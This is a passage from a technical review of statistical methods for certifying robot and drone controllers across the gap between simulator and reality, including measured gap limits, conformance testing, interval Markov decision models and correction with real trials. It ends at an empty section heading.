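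An engineer cannot tell directly from flight data when the relation fails, because the simulated drone with the same noise exists only in the proof. If the real drone ends a step three feet lower than the simulator's average prediction, the cause could be noise of two standard deviations or a push three times the assumed limit. The engineer can only compare the distributions of many simulated and real steps, and that comparison has sampling error.

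## Measuring the gap between simulator and system

The one-foot limit on the drone's unmodelled push was an assumption. Several methods replace such assumptions with measurements. An engineer starts the real machine and its model from the same state, gives both the same command, and records how far apart they end up. The engineer then uses these measurements to derive a limit that should also hold for untested states and commands.

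These methods mainly measure errors in the dynamics. They can miss sensor errors and unfamiliar starting states. They can also miss what the review *Physical AI* (2026) calls an objective gap, where success in simulation is not success in reality. For example, a simulator might count an insertion as successful because the part reached the right depth, even though the part would not hold in a real fixture.

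### The largest error in a sample

Akella, Ubellacker and Ames (2022), in *Safety-Critical Controller Verification via Sim2Real Gap Quantification*, compare a robot with a very simple model, a "unicycle" that has a position and a heading and can only drive and turn. In each trial, they bring the robot to a random state, give it a random command, and record the distance between its state one model step later and the model's prediction. The largest distance in N trials, Λ, is their estimate of the gap. If the trials are independent draws from a distribution π over states and commands, then with confidence at least

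1 − (1 − e)^N,

a new draw from π has an error of at most Λ with probability at least 1 − e.

To see why, take the error level that a share e of draws exceed. If any trial exceeds it, so does Λ, in which case at most a share e of future draws can exceed Λ. The chance that all N trials stay below that level is (1 − e)^N, by the same calculation as for N test runs without a failure. For e = 0.5% and 95% confidence, N must be at least 598. Further trials can raise Λ but never lower it, so a larger sample improves the coverage but doesn't tighten the limit.

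Akella and colleagues tried the method on a four-legged robot and on the Robotarium, a remotely operated arena of small wheeled robots. They sent each robot to a random waypoint, applied a random command and measured the error. They then held the command for another second or two so the next trial would start from an almost unrelated state.

Next, they added a random disturbance to the unicycle model at each step, drawn uniformly from all disturbances no larger than Λ. In this noisier model, they tested controllers on random obstacle courses of up to 200 steps. They accepted a controller once 300 simulated runs supported a success probability of at least 99% at 95% confidence, and then ran it on the hardware.

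| | Robotarium | Four-legged robot |
|---|---|---|
| Length of one model step | 0.033 seconds | 0.1 seconds |
| Trials used to measure the gap | 600 | 100 |
| Share of errors covered, at 95% confidence | 99.5% | 97% |
| Obstacles on each course | 10 fixed, 3 moving | 5 fixed |
| Hardware runs, all successful | 40 | 10 |
| Success probability that the hardware runs alone support, at 95% confidence | 92.8% | 74.1% |

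At least ten sets of controllers were tried before one was accepted for each robot, so the 99% figure needs a correction for selection, but a further 20,000 simulated runs confirmed it in the noisier model. The hardware results agree with the prediction but are too few to confirm 99%, since a controller that fails 5% of the time would still complete 40 runs without a failure 13% of the time.

### From one step to a whole run

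Akella and colleagues claim that the procedure produces controllers with "an arbitrarily high probability" of safe behaviour on hardware. Their theorems cover the one-step errors and the simulated runs separately, and the inference from these results to behaviour on hardware has several weak points.

The coverage applies to one step, but a run has up to 200. If errors above Λ occurred independently in 0.5% of steps, 63% of Robotarium runs would contain at least one. If they occurred in 3% of steps, 99.8% of the four-legged robot's runs would. Most of these errors would probably do no harm, because the controller can correct them. But the noisier model never produces an error above Λ, so it cannot be used to check whether the controller corrects them. To cover all 200 steps of a run with probability 99%, e must be 0.005%, which requires about 60,000 trials.

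The probability is also an average over π, while the errors a controller encounters depend on how it moves the robot. If only sharp turns at full speed produce errors above Λ, they might make up 0.5% of random draws but 10% of the steps of a controller that takes corners this way. *Physical AI* notes that running in a closed loop amplifies any gap, because an error can take the robot to a state where the next error is larger. Akella and colleagues checked the Robotarium's limit against 2,400 observations, and it covered at least 99.5% of them. All of these observations came from the same random procedure, so the check supports the theorem but doesn't test whether the limit holds when a controller chooses the moves.

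The uniform disturbance is a further weakness, because the measurement limits the size of the errors but not their pattern, and real errors may all point the same way. Suppose the limit is 1 centimetre per step and the controller removes 10% of any sideways deviation at each step. With uniform random errors between −1 and 1 centimetre, the deviation has a standard deviation of about 1.3 centimetres, so the simulated robot practically never hits a wall 8 centimetres away. A real robot with a steady error of 1 centimetre drifts towards a deviation of 10 centimetres and hits the wall after 16 steps. The errors stay within the measured limit in both cases. Checking the controller against the worst sequence of disturbances, as in the game against nature, would reveal this failure, but that calculation is much harder than sampling runs.

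### Limits that vary with the state and the command

Measuring the gap with a single number allows for the same error everywhere. The Robotarium's Λ was 0.198, in a norm that combines positions in metres with a heading in radians. The robots travel at most 0.7 centimetres in a step, so an error of 0.198 presumably came mostly from the heading, but the set of allowed disturbances includes position errors just as large.

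Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap (2024), in *Towards Mitigating Sim2Real Gaps*, estimate a simulation-gap function instead. It gives a separate limit γᵢ(x, u) for each coordinate i of the next state, depending on the current state x and the command u:

|f̂ᵢ(x, u) − fᵢ(x, u)| ≤ γᵢ(x, u).

Here f is a simple mathematical model and f̂ is a detailed simulator. The method uses a grid in which every state lies within a distance ε of a grid point, and runs both models for one step from each grid point with each command. It then fits a function, such as a polynomial, that lies above all the recorded errors and has the smallest possible maximum. Adding Lε to this function covers the states between grid points, where L limits how fast the error and the fitted function can change with the state.

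For a pendulum in the simulator PyBullet, refining the grid from ε = 0.0110 to 0.0022 cut the largest bound on the velocity error from 0.203 to 0.056. A controller designed for the simple model alone let the pendulum leave its permitted range in PyBullet, while one designed with the gap function kept it inside, though from a smaller set of starting states.

Sangeerth and colleagues say the result has "100% correctness guarantees", but these depend on L, which they estimate from data. If the error has a narrow peak between grid points, the estimate can be too low and the limit wrong. For a robot whose foot strikes the ground, a tiny change in height can decide whether there is an impact within the time step, so L may be enormous or infinite. The size of the grid is also a problem. For the pendulum, which has two state variables and 25 possible commands, a square grid with ε = 0.0022 requires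 about a million comparisons. A quadrotor with twelve state variables would need a trillion grid points even with only ten per variable.

*Quantification of Sim2Real Gap via Neural Simulation Gap Function* (Sangeerth and Jagtap, 2025) replaces the polynomial with a neural network, which can follow the errors more closely. The allowance for states and commands between grid points can cancel this advantage. For a wheeled robot in the simulator Gazebo, the network's largest value was 0.11 metres along one axis. The allowance adds about 0.20 metres, using the paper's formula and reported constants. The total of 0.31 metres is slightly more than the robot can travel along that axis in a step.

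These two methods assume that a state and a command always lead to the same next state. In March 2026, *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions* reported a test in which this assumption did not hold. A controller built with the 2024 method for a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot, was run 1,000 times from one starting state, with random variation, in Gazebo, the kind of simulator the method was designed for. The robot hit an obstacle in 44 runs, so the method's guarantee failed.

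The new method runs the simulator 1,000 times for each grid point and command, then bounds the difference between the average next state and the simple model's prediction. The bound includes a margin for error in the average, calculated with Chebyshev's inequality. A controller built with this gap function had no collisions in 1,000 runs from the same starting state, which supports a collision probability of at most 0.3% from that state.

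The theorem's guarantee is weaker than this result. It covers the expected trajectory, with a stated probability of 95.95%. If half of the runs drift into the left wall of a corridor and half into the right, the expected trajectory still goes safely down the middle. The probability also applies to each state and command separately, but the limits must hold at every state the controller visits, and the proof does not correct for this. The limits are also loose, since the published gap function allows a position error of 0.11 metres per step, while the robot can drive at most 0.01 metres in that time. No controller could hold the robot's position against a steady disturbance of that size. The paper omits the details of the controller design, so it is unclear how the gap function led to the good result.

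All three papers use a detailed simulator in place of the real system. They measure the gap between a simple model and Gazebo or PyBullet, assuming that these simulators are close to the real machine, and the 2026 paper leaves measurements on real systems to future work. The choice is understandable, because a program can start a simulated robot in exactly the same state 1,000 times before moving on to the next grid point, which nobody can do with a physical robot. But a real-world certificate also depends on the gap between Gazebo and the physical robot, which remains unmeasured.

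### Comparing whole runs

Conformance methods avoid adding up one-step errors by comparing whole runs. *Data-Driven Identification of Uncertainty Sets with Conformance Guarantees* shows why the method of comparison matters. In its example, a pendulum at rest receives a single unknown shift of either a or −a, and its next two measured angles are then equal, so the model can produce the sequences (a, a) and (−a, −a). If the real pendulum produces (a, −a), the run passes reachset conformance, which checks each time step separately, because each angle is possible at its own time. The run fails trace conformance, which requires the model to reproduce the entire sequence.

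Reachset conformance is enough to transfer a requirement such as "never exceed this angle". A requirement that links different times, such as "stay on the side where you start", needs trace conformance. The method enlarges an existing model's sets of possible disturbances as little as it can until the model covers every measured run. It also bounds the probability that the model fails to cover a new run. This bound applies to the whole run, so it doesn't have to be multiplied by the number of steps. But the engineer must then verify every behaviour that the enlarged model allows.

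Qin, Hashemi and colleagues (2023), in *Conformance Testing for Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems*, instead measure a distance between paired runs, such as the largest difference in altitude at any moment. Two systems are (ε, δ)-conformant if, given the same input, their runs stay within ε of each other with probability at least 1 − δ. The "input" can include the starting state and physical parameters. Their transference theorem then carries a guarantee from one system to the other. For the robustness value of an STL formula, with distance measured in this way, it states:

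if system 1 has robustness at least c with probability at least 1 − δ′,
then system 2 has robustness at least c − ε with probability at least 1 − δ − δ′.

Suppose 99% of simulated flights clear the 60-foot floor by at least 5 feet, and 95% of real flights stay within 3 feet of their paired simulated flights. At most 1% of pairs fail the first condition and at most 5% fail the second, so at least 94% meet both. In those pairs, the real drone clears the floor by at least 2 feet. The proof is the same as for approximate simulation relations, but ε (here 3 feet) and δ (here 5%) come from data instead of equations. Qin and colleagues choose ε by conformal prediction, using the distance between paired runs as the score. For δ = 5%, this takes at least 19 pairs.

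The theorem held in the experiments, but it often led to no useful conclusion. In one experiment, two controllers steered a simple simulated car through a series of target regions. The first controller had a robustness of at least 0.30 in 95% of runs, and paired runs stayed within 0.71 of each other in 95% of cases. The transferred bound for the second controller was therefore 0.30 − 0.71 = −0.41, which does not rule out failure. The second controller's measured robustness was at least 0.11 in 95% of runs.

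The same happened with two lane-keeping controllers in the driving simulator CARLA, which had to keep the car within 2.25 metres of the lane's centre. The distance ε was 1.88. The starting positions were spread evenly up to 1 metre either side of the centre, so no controller could have a margin above 1.30 metres in more than 95% of runs. The transferred bound was therefore at best −0.58. All the comparisons were between simulated systems, so they test the theorem but don't show how large ε is between a simulator and a physical machine.

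Part of the distance can come from how real and simulated runs are paired. Qin and colleagues prove that two systems with identical distributions can fail to conform. If each independently produces a random number between 0 and 10, the two numbers are within 1 of each other only 19% of the time. An engineer can give a real drone and a simulated one the same starting state and commands, but not the same gusts. If a hovering drone's altitude varies with a standard deviation of 2 feet, a real flight and an independent run of a perfect simulator differ by more than 5.5 feet at a given moment in 5% of pairs. The theorem holds for any pairing, but independent noise makes ε larger than the simulator's error.

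Pairs of simulated and real trials can also be hard to obtain. Chen and Weng (2026), in *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates*, point out that matching the trials, for example by moving the same box from the same position in both, puts heavy demands on robot testing and may be impossible when no simulated situation reliably corresponds to the real one.

Measuring ε, like measuring α, takes real runs of the finished policy, and those runs could certify the policy directly. The advantage of ε is that it doesn't depend on the specification, so if someone adds a new altitude limit later, the engineer can check it with simulated runs and reuse the same ε.

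*Probabilistic Conformance for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Wang, Zarei and colleagues, 2021) had earlier compared satisfaction probabilities without pairing runs. Its test covers a family of specifications, such as "reach the target within t seconds" for every t. In this example, the satisfaction probability as a function of t is the cumulative distribution of arrival times. The largest difference between two systems' satisfaction probabilities is therefore the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance between their arrival times, a two-sided version of the distance that Vincent and colleagues call α. The test draws runs from both systems until it can decide, at a chosen confidence level, whether this distance is below a tolerance c.

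They applied it to two published models of a Toyota engine, a detailed one and a simplified one meant to represent it, and compared how soon the air-to-fuel ratio comes within 5% of its target. The measured distance was 1.00, the largest possible, so at some time limit every sampled run of one model had reached the target range and no sampled run of the other had. Between 8 and 39 runs were enough to reject conformance. The algorithm recalculates its confidence as it adds runs and stops once that confidence is high enough, without correcting for the repeated checks, but a difference this large leaves little doubt about the rejection.

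The test is better suited to detecting inaccurate simulators, because showing that a simulator is accurate takes far more data. If the observed distance is one percentage point and the tolerance is two, the formula requires about 18,400 real runs for 95% confidence, even with unlimited simulation.

Wang and colleagues also propose it for comparing a single system under two conditions. They cite the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which software controlled the engine differently in laboratory tests and on the road. Such a comparison can expose a policy that behaves differently in its simulator than in the real system, provided the difference appears in some of the real runs compared.

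### The measured gap is a certificate too

Akella and colleagues' result has the same form as the certificate it is meant to support. Each trial is a run of one step, the specification is "the error is at most Λ", and the satisfaction probability is at least 99.5% at 95% confidence. It therefore has the same premises. If the 600 trials took place on a clean floor with charged batteries, they support no conclusion about a dusty floor or a weak battery. An engineer could measure how far the conditions in use differ from those in the trials, but that measurement would be another sample from another distribution, with the same premises again. (Each measurement also has its own confidence level. A gap and a simulated certificate at 95% each are both correct with a guaranteed confidence of only 90%.)

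The engineer can stop this regress with an assumption, such as a value for κ, Dann and colleagues' limit on how much more often a policy visits any states and commands than the data do. Errors above Λ then occur in at most a fraction κe of the policy's steps, and a run of H steps contains one with probability at most κHe. With κ = 10 and H = 200, keeping this probability at 5% or less requires e to be at most 0.0025%, which takes about 120,000 one-step trials to show. Certifying the policy directly at 95% takes 59 real runs without a failure, or 11,800 steps. The one-step method needs about κ times as many real steps, and it still requires a proof that the policy can handle every disturbance up to Λ.

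The extra real data can be worth collecting because the same trials can be reused for every policy with κ at most 10, while direct certification needs new trials whenever someone retrains the policy. By this count, the one-step method needs less real data in total from the eleventh policy onwards. One-step trials can also be safer, since they don't require an untested policy to control the robot for a whole run.

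Assumptions about the physics can reduce the number of trials much further. If the engineer knows how quickly the error can change with speed, measurements at a few speeds also bound the error at the speeds in between. Such an assumption may be easier to defend than a claim about how often a new policy fails, because it concerns the machine and not the policy.

κ itself is harder to justify. Before deployment, the engineer can estimate where a new policy will go only by running it in the simulator. If the simulator omits the air current that pushes the drone towards a wall, it will also underestimate how often the drone flies near the wall.

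## Interval models learned from data

Records of real transitions can also replace a simulator. If the system has a manageable number of states, an engineer can count how often each action led from one state to another, work out which transition probabilities fit those counts, and certify the policy against all of them. The usual model is the interval Markov decision process (interval MDP), which gives an interval for each transition probability instead of a single number. The records may come from other policies, because the system's response to an action does not depend on why the action was chosen.

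### From counts to a guarantee

*Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs* (Schnitzer, Abate and Parker, 2026) describes the standard procedure. If the records contain N uses of action a in state s, and k of these led to state s′, then k/N estimates the transition probability. A binomial confidence interval around k/N allows for sampling error.

The intervals must all be correct at the same time, so the engineer divides the permitted error rate among them. With 100 unknown transitions and a total error rate of 5%, each interval gets an error rate γ of 0.05%. The chances of error then add up to at most 5%, so with 95% confidence the true system is one of the models that the interval MDP allows. Hoeffding's inequality gives a half-width of

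√(ln(2/γ) / 2N),

which is 0.064 for 1,000 samples. Dividing the error rate is cheap because γ appears inside a logarithm. With 10,000 transitions instead of 100, the half-width is 0.080.

The next step is to find the lowest satisfaction probability that the intervals allow. *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, a survey by Suilen, Badings and colleagues (2024), explains how to do this with robust value iteration. The method works like Yang's game against nature, except that the opponent picks transition probabilities from the intervals. Let V(s) be the worst-case probability of meeting the specification from state s. It is 1 if the run has already met the specification and 0 if it no longer can. For every other state, the method repeatedly replaces V(s) with the lowest average of V over the next states, weighted by transition probabilities from the intervals. With a limit of H steps, it does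 this H times. For reaching a goal with no time limit, it continues until the values settle.

Finding the lowest average only requires sorting the next states by their value. Suppose a drone's action has three possible results:

| Next state | V | Interval | Worst-case probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crashed | 0 | 0.01 to 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Off course | 0.6 | 0.05 to 0.20 | 0.15 |
| On course | 0.9 | 0.80 to 0.94 | 0.80 |

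Each next state first gets its lower bound, which uses 0.86 of the probability. The remaining 0.14 goes to the worst states first. "Crashed" gets 0.04, which brings it to its upper bound, and "off course" gets the other 0.10. The new value is 0.15 × 0.6 + 0.80 × 0.9 = 0.81.

The opponent chooses probabilities separately for each state and action (the set of models is rectangular) and may choose differently on each visit. The guarantee therefore also covers a system whose probabilities change over time, as long as they stay inside the intervals. The intervals account only for sampling error, so they shrink as data accumulate, and the guarantee then tolerates less change.

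For more complicated specifications, the state must also record progress on the task. *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* (2026) extends the method to all LTL requirements. Verification becomes harder if an interval runs from zero to a positive number, because the opponent can then decide whether the transition exists.

Suppose a drone must complete ten successive steps, and each step succeeded in 990 of 1,000 recorded samples. The estimated probability of completing all ten is 0.99^10, or about 0.90. With Hoeffding intervals and 100 transitions in the whole model, the lower bound for each step is 0.926, so the certified probability is 0.926^10, or about 0.46.

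### Why count transitions instead of runs

The interval model is a poor choice if the engineer can run the finished policy. A thousand complete runs provide about as much data as the example uses. If 904 of them succeed, the Clopper-Pearson lower bound on the success probability is 0.89 at 95% confidence. Kueffner and colleagues note that sampling whole runs is often much faster when the system's behaviour is already fixed.

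Counting transitions also gives intervals that hold for every policy at once, as in Nazeri and colleagues' method, so the engineer can choose among policies without correcting for selection. It can certify requirements with no time limit if the engineer knows which transitions are possible or has a minimum transition probability.

A learned interval model can also bound the probability of rare failures that require several things to go wrong. Suppose a crash requires three backups to fail in succession, and each backup fails in 50 of 1,000 separate tests. Clopper-Pearson intervals with the same error rate put each failure probability below about 0.079. The crash probability is then at most 0.079³, or about 0.05%. Supporting that bound with complete runs would take about 6,000 runs without a crash. This reduction in testing depends on being able to start a test with the first or second backup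 already out of action, because otherwise few runs would reach the third.

### Tighter intervals

Much of the gap between 0.46 and 0.90 comes from the choice of interval. The table compares the results of different methods on the same data, each with an error rate of 0.05% per transition.

| Method | Lower bound per step | Certified for ten steps |
|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | 0.926 | 0.46 |
| Confidence sequence, valid at every sample size | 0.965 | 0.70 |
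| Clopper-Pearson | 0.974 | 0.77 |
| Clopper-Pearson, all ten steps known to share one probability | 0.986 | 0.87 |

Hoeffding's inequality allows for the largest possible variance, which occurs at a probability of 0.5. A transition with probability 0.99 varies much less between samples, and intervals designed for binomial data exploit this. Schnitzer, Abate and Parker (2024), in *Certifiably Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Environments*, credit *What Are the Odds?* (2024) with showing how much this tightens learned models.

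They use the Wilson interval with continuity correction, which relies on a normal approximation that can fail for rare transitions at very small error rates. For example, a transition with a true probability of 0.000019 occurs at least once in 1,000 samples about 1.9% of the time, and the Wilson interval then lies entirely above the true value. The permitted error rate in the example is only 0.05%. The effect on a certified probability would usually be tiny, but the stated confidence is no longer guaranteed. Clopper-Pearson intervals avoid this problem.

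### Transitions that share a cause

Ordinary interval models ignore any link between transitions. *Learning Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Markov Decision Processes* (Rickard, Abate and Margellos, 2023) points out that this makes them conservative, for the same reason as in the earlier example of two gates in a steady wind.

If two transitions have the same unknown probability, the engineer can pool their samples, as in the last row of the table. Schnitzer and colleagues extend this to transitions whose probabilities are different formulas in the same unknown quantities. Suppose a message gets through a radio link with probability θ at position A and 0.8θ at position B, where θ is unknown. The data give intervals of 0.90 to 0.98 at A and 0.76 to 0.85 at B. The interval at B implies that θ is at least 0.76 / 0.8 = 0.95, so θ lies between 0.95 and 0.98. The guaranteed probability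 that one message from each position gets through rises from 0.90 × 0.76 = 0.68 to 0.95 × 0.76 = 0.72.

Ideally, the worst case would use one value of θ throughout the run, but finding the best policy under that restriction is NP-hard in general. Schnitzer and colleagues therefore propose three relaxations. Each remains valid because it includes every model consistent with the data, along with some that are not. The tightest lets the opponent choose a different θ for each state and action. The next recalculates an interval for each formula, using all the data. The coarsest calculates an interval for each unknown quantity and derives everything else from those intervals.

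The tests of the relaxations used 100,000 simulated runs and a confidence of 99.9%. Each test calculated the lowest and highest values that the learned model allows for the truly optimal policy. The table covers the smallest versions of two benchmarks, an aircraft collision-avoidance problem and a Mars rover that communicates through two unreliable satellite channels.

| Uncertainty allowed | Aircraft | Mars rover |
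|---|---|---|
| Ordinary intervals with pooling | 0.670 to 0.814 | 0 to 0.797 |
| Interval for each unknown quantity | 0.618 to 0.828 | 0.177 to 0.833 |
| Interval for each formula | 0.719 to 0.767 | 0.488 to 0.515 |
| Separate θ for each state and action | 0.725 to 0.761 | no result within two hours |

For the rover, using an interval for each formula gives a guarantee of 0.488, while ordinary intervals give none from the same data. The extra computation increased the total time from 92 to 115 seconds.

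The improvement depends on the formulas being right. If the interval at A had been 0.90 to 0.94, no value of θ would have fitted both positions. With correct formulas, such a contradiction occurs with probability at most the total error rate, so it is evidence against them. But wrong formulas don't always produce a contradiction. Suppose a hill lowers the link's reliability to 0.92 at A, while it is 0.97 at B. Both original intervals are still correct, and the calculation still certifies 0.722, but the true probability is only 0.92 × 0.8 × 0.97, or 0.714. The ordinary interval model's bound of 0.68 would have been valid.

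### Collecting data until the result is good enough

An engineer who finds the certified probability too low will usually collect more data and recalculate. As with repeated checks on a count of failures, this can invalidate the stated confidence. In June 2026, Kueffner and colleagues pointed out that most published methods for learning interval MDPs recalculate in this way, which breaks their correctness proofs. They prove that, for some transition probabilities and small enough error rates, the usual intervals will eventually exclude the true value with probability 1 if someone keeps checking. They could not find a case in which existing programs based on Hoeffding's inequality fail reliably, because Hoeffding intervals are so loose.

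Their remedy is a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that are all correct at once with the stated confidence. One way to build it is to test every candidate value q of a transition's probability with an imaginary bet. A gambler starts with a stake of 1 and, before each sample, uses the earlier samples to predict the transition's probability as p. If the transition occurs, the gambler's wealth is multiplied by p/q, and otherwise by (1 − p)/(1 − q). If q is the true probability, the expected wealth stays at 1, and the chance that the wealth ever reaches 1/γ is at most γ. The engineer discards each q for which the wealth has reached 1/γ. The remaining values form an interval that is anytime-valid, so the engineer may check it after every sample and stop at any time. In the ten-step example, using this interval reduces the certified probability only from 0.77 to 0.70.

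Kueffner and colleagues also apply the bet directly to the average of V over the next states. This avoids estimating the individual probabilities, so the error rate has to be divided only among state-action pairs. They compared 20 methods on standard benchmarks by the number of samples each needed to reach a preset precision. Averaged over the benchmarks, the new test needed 1.3 times as many samples as the best method for each model, while their corrected version of the method in *PAC Statistical Model Checking for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Games* (2019) needed 50 times as many. The task was to find the highest achievable probability, and the algorithm could choose which actions to sample, so the saving may be smaller for a fixed policy or a fixed set of records.

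### Learning while the environment changes

Confidence intervals and confidence sequences both assume that the transition probabilities stay the same while the data come in. Suilen, Parker and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Anytime Learning of Markov Decision Processes*, developed intervals that can adapt when they don't. Each interval has a strength n, the number of samples it counts as worth. After N new samples with k occurrences of the transition, the new lower bound is

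(n × old lower bound + k) / (n + N),

and the upper bound follows the same rule. The method keeps a smaller and a larger value of n, and uses the smaller one when the new data conflict with the old interval.

Suppose a step's success probability has an interval of 0.90 to 0.95 and a smaller strength of 100. The environment then changes, and only 60 of the next 100 attempts succeed. The interval shifts to 0.750 to 0.775. If the engineer had capped the smaller strength at 20, it would have shifted further, to 0.650 to 0.658. A lower cap makes the method adapt faster, but it also makes the interval less stable when the environment isn't changing.

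They tested this on a chain of 30 states. One action moves forward with probability 0.95 and otherwise returns to the start, a second has these probabilities reversed, and a third moves forward half the time. After 100 to 100,000 runs, they swapped the probabilities, so the opposite action became best. Of the methods tested, only theirs found the best policy both before and after the change. They left out intervals with a PAC guarantee because these "lose all meaning" when the distribution changes.

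The adaptive intervals have no such guarantee even in a stable environment. In the example above, the true success probability after the change could well be 0.60, which both new intervals exclude. The width also shrinks in proportion to 1/N, while sampling error shrinks only in proportion to 1/√N. With the paper's default settings, a true probability of 0.99 and 100,000 samples in one batch, the lower bound is too high about 38% of the time, though only by a tiny amount. In Suilen and colleagues' experiments, the predicted performance was usually below the true performance, with some exceptions. The method is therefore a good way to keep a policy up to date, but the numbers it produces are not satisfaction certificates. (Their comparison method, based on Hoeffding's inequality, also has a misprint or an error. The published formula divides the half-width by the number of transitions, instead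 of dividing the error rate. In the example with 100 transitions, this would give a half-width of 0.0004 instead of 0.064.)

### Many environments from an unknown distribution

A drone's transition probabilities may change from day to day with the weather. Schnitzer and colleagues certify a policy for a new day without knowing how the weather varies or the exact transition probabilities on any particular day. The engineer sees only a sample of environments, here days, and only a sample of transitions from each.

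One method trains the policy on one set of environments and holds back another set for verification. For each held-back environment, it learns an interval MDP and computes a lower bound on the policy's satisfaction probability. It reports the lowest of these bounds, together with a limit on the risk that the policy does worse than this in a new environment.

If the satisfaction probabilities were known exactly, the risk could be calculated as for test runs without a failure. With 300 environments and 99% confidence, the risk of a new environment being worse than all of them is at most 1 − 0.01^(1/300), or 1.5%. But each lower bound has a chance of being wrong, which they set at 0.01%. The guaranteed probability that all 300 are correct is then only about 97%, too low for an overall confidence of 99%. Their theorem therefore allows for a few incorrect bounds, which need not be identified,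 but gives a higher limit on the risk.

The table shows results for three benchmarks, with up to a million simulated runs in each environment. The observed risk comes from 1,000 new environments.

| | Drone among obstacles | Aircraft collision avoidance | Semi-autonomous vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|
| True worst satisfaction probability in the verification set | 0.711 | 0.595 | 0.785 |
| Certified satisfaction probability | 0.710 | 0.590 | 0.777 |
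| Limit on the risk | 2.7% | 2.7% | 2.7% |
| Observed risk | 0.3% | 0.4% | 0.4% |

For the drone, the certificate guarantees with 99% confidence that, in at least 97.3% of environments, the policy has at least a 0.71 probability of reaching its goal without a collision. The engineer can also certify a higher satisfaction probability by ignoring the worst few environments, but the risk is then higher. Ignoring the ten worst raises the limit on the risk to 7.5%, and the drone's observed risk in that case was 5.7%.

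Most of the increase in the risk limit from the second layer is avoidable. If each interval MDP has an error rate of 0.001% instead of 0.01%, all 300 bounds are correct with probability at least 99.7%. The remaining 0.7% of the error budget then gives a risk limit of 1.6%. The intervals become only slightly wider, again because of the logarithm.

An engineer could instead fly the policy once in each of many random environments and count the successes. This would need no model, but it would certify only the average success rate over environments. Like an average over starting states, that rate can be high even if the policy fails every time at the one site where an operator uses it.

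The guarantee applies only to environments from the same distribution as the sample. If all the sampled days are in summer, it does not cover winter. A million runs in each of 300 environments is also 300 million runs, far more than a physical drone could supply. Schnitzer and colleagues mention simulated environments as an alternative to real flights, but the distribution then describes simulated weather.

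### The remaining premises

Kueffner and colleagues state that their method and the others they discuss require fully observed states, meaning that the engineer can see exactly which state the system is in. The engineer also has to divide a drone's position and speed into a finite number of cells. The drone's exact position and speed within a cell can affect what happens next, so the intervals need to allow for this, as those of Nazeri and colleagues do.

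**Markov dynamics** means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. A hidden fault can violate this. In the example with three backups, suppose one drone in ten has a corroded connector that makes each backup fail half the time, and backups on the other drones never fail. In separate tests on randomly chosen drones, each backup fails 5% of the time, as before, so the model's upper bound on the crash probability is still about 0.05%. The true probability is 0.1 × 0.5³, or 1.25%, because all three backups are unreliable on the same drones.

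The data must come from a fixed source. If a step never fails in summer and fails 2% of the time in winter, equal amounts of data from both seasons give a narrow interval around 1%. The certified probability of completing ten steps without failure is then nearly 0.90, but the true probability in winter is 0.98^10, or about 0.82.

A strong certificate requires enough data on every relevant transition. If the policy uses an action that was never tried in some state, the interval for the probability of each possible next state runs from 0 to 1, and the worst case is usually failure. Missing data therefore weaken the certificate but don't make it false. A learned world model, by contrast, may predict success for actions absent from its training data. An interval model's certificate can still be false if the system breaks down in a way that no state in the model represents.

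### Samples from a simulator

If the transitions come from a simulator, more data narrows the intervals around the simulator's probabilities, which can make the certificate false, as with counts of failed runs. Suppose each of the ten steps succeeds with probability 0.99 in simulation but 0.97 in reality. The true probability of completing all ten is then 0.74. With Hoeffding intervals and 1,000 samples, the certified lower bound is 0.46, which is valid, but with 100,000 samples it rises to 0.85, above the true probability.

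An interval model can allow for simulator mismatch in a simple way. If the total variation distance between the simulated and real next-state distributions is at most e, no transition probability differs by more than e. The engineer can therefore widen every interval by e in both directions and run robust value iteration again. In the example, e is 0.02, and the certified probability with 100,000 samples becomes 0.69, which is valid. As in Yang's game, the calculation accounts for any recovery in the model. A transition missing from the simulator also needs an interval, from 0 to e, or the widened model still excludes it. As with the horizon bound, e has to come from outside the simulator.

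## Correcting simulation results with real trials

Widening an interval model by e requires a limit on the simulator's error, as do the robust bounds and ambiguity sets. An engineer who can run the finished policy on the real machine a few dozen times can instead estimate the average error in the simulated success rate and subtract it.

### Subtracting the average error

Call the conditions at the start of a run a setting, for example which object lies on a table and where. The engineer draws many settings at random from the distribution of interest and picks n of them at random for paired trials, in which the policy runs once on the real robot and once in the simulator. In the other N settings, it runs only in the simulator. Each run scores 1 if it meets the specification and 0 if it doesn't. Then

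estimate = simulated success rate in the N other settings + (real − simulated success rate) in the n paired settings.

This is the basic estimator of prediction-powered inference, a statistical method that Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, credit to Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023). The first term has expected value p_sim, the simulated satisfaction probability, and the bracket has expected value p_real − p_sim, so the estimate has expected value p_real, the real satisfaction probability. The estimate is therefore unbiased whatever the simulator's quality, even if the simulator's results are coin tosses, though it would then be noisy.

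Suppose a robot arm attempts 100 paired trials. It succeeds both in simulation and in reality in 78 of them, only in simulation in 12, only in reality in 2, and in neither in 8. Its success rate in these trials is 80% in reality and 90% in simulation. In 10,000 other settings, the simulated success rate is 88%. The estimated real success rate is therefore 88% + (80% − 90%) = 78%. This is lower than the 80% observed on the real arm because the 100 paired settings were slightly easier in simulation than the other 10,000.

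The satisfaction probability is the average of a 0-or-1 outcome, so the method applies to certificates unchanged. It requires the paired settings and the simulation-only settings to come from the same distribution. The engineer must also freeze the simulator before the paired trials, because tuning it to reproduce those trials would make the measured error too small.

### The limit set by the paired trials

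If the two groups of settings are independent, the variance of the estimate is

Var(simulated outcome)/N + Var(real − simulated outcome)/n.

Running more simulations shrinks only the first term. In the example, the real-minus-simulated difference has variance 0.14 − 0.1² = 0.13, so the standard error cannot fall below √(0.13/100), or 3.6 percentage points. The 100 real trials alone give a standard error of 4.0 points, so adding the simulator makes them as informative as at most about 123 real trials.

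Subtraction helps only if the differences vary less than the real outcomes. For pass-or-fail outcomes and unlimited simulation, this means the real success rate must be more than 50 percentage points higher in settings where the simulated run succeeds than in settings where it fails. In the example, these rates are 78/90 and 2/10, a difference of 67 points.

### SureSim on a robot arm

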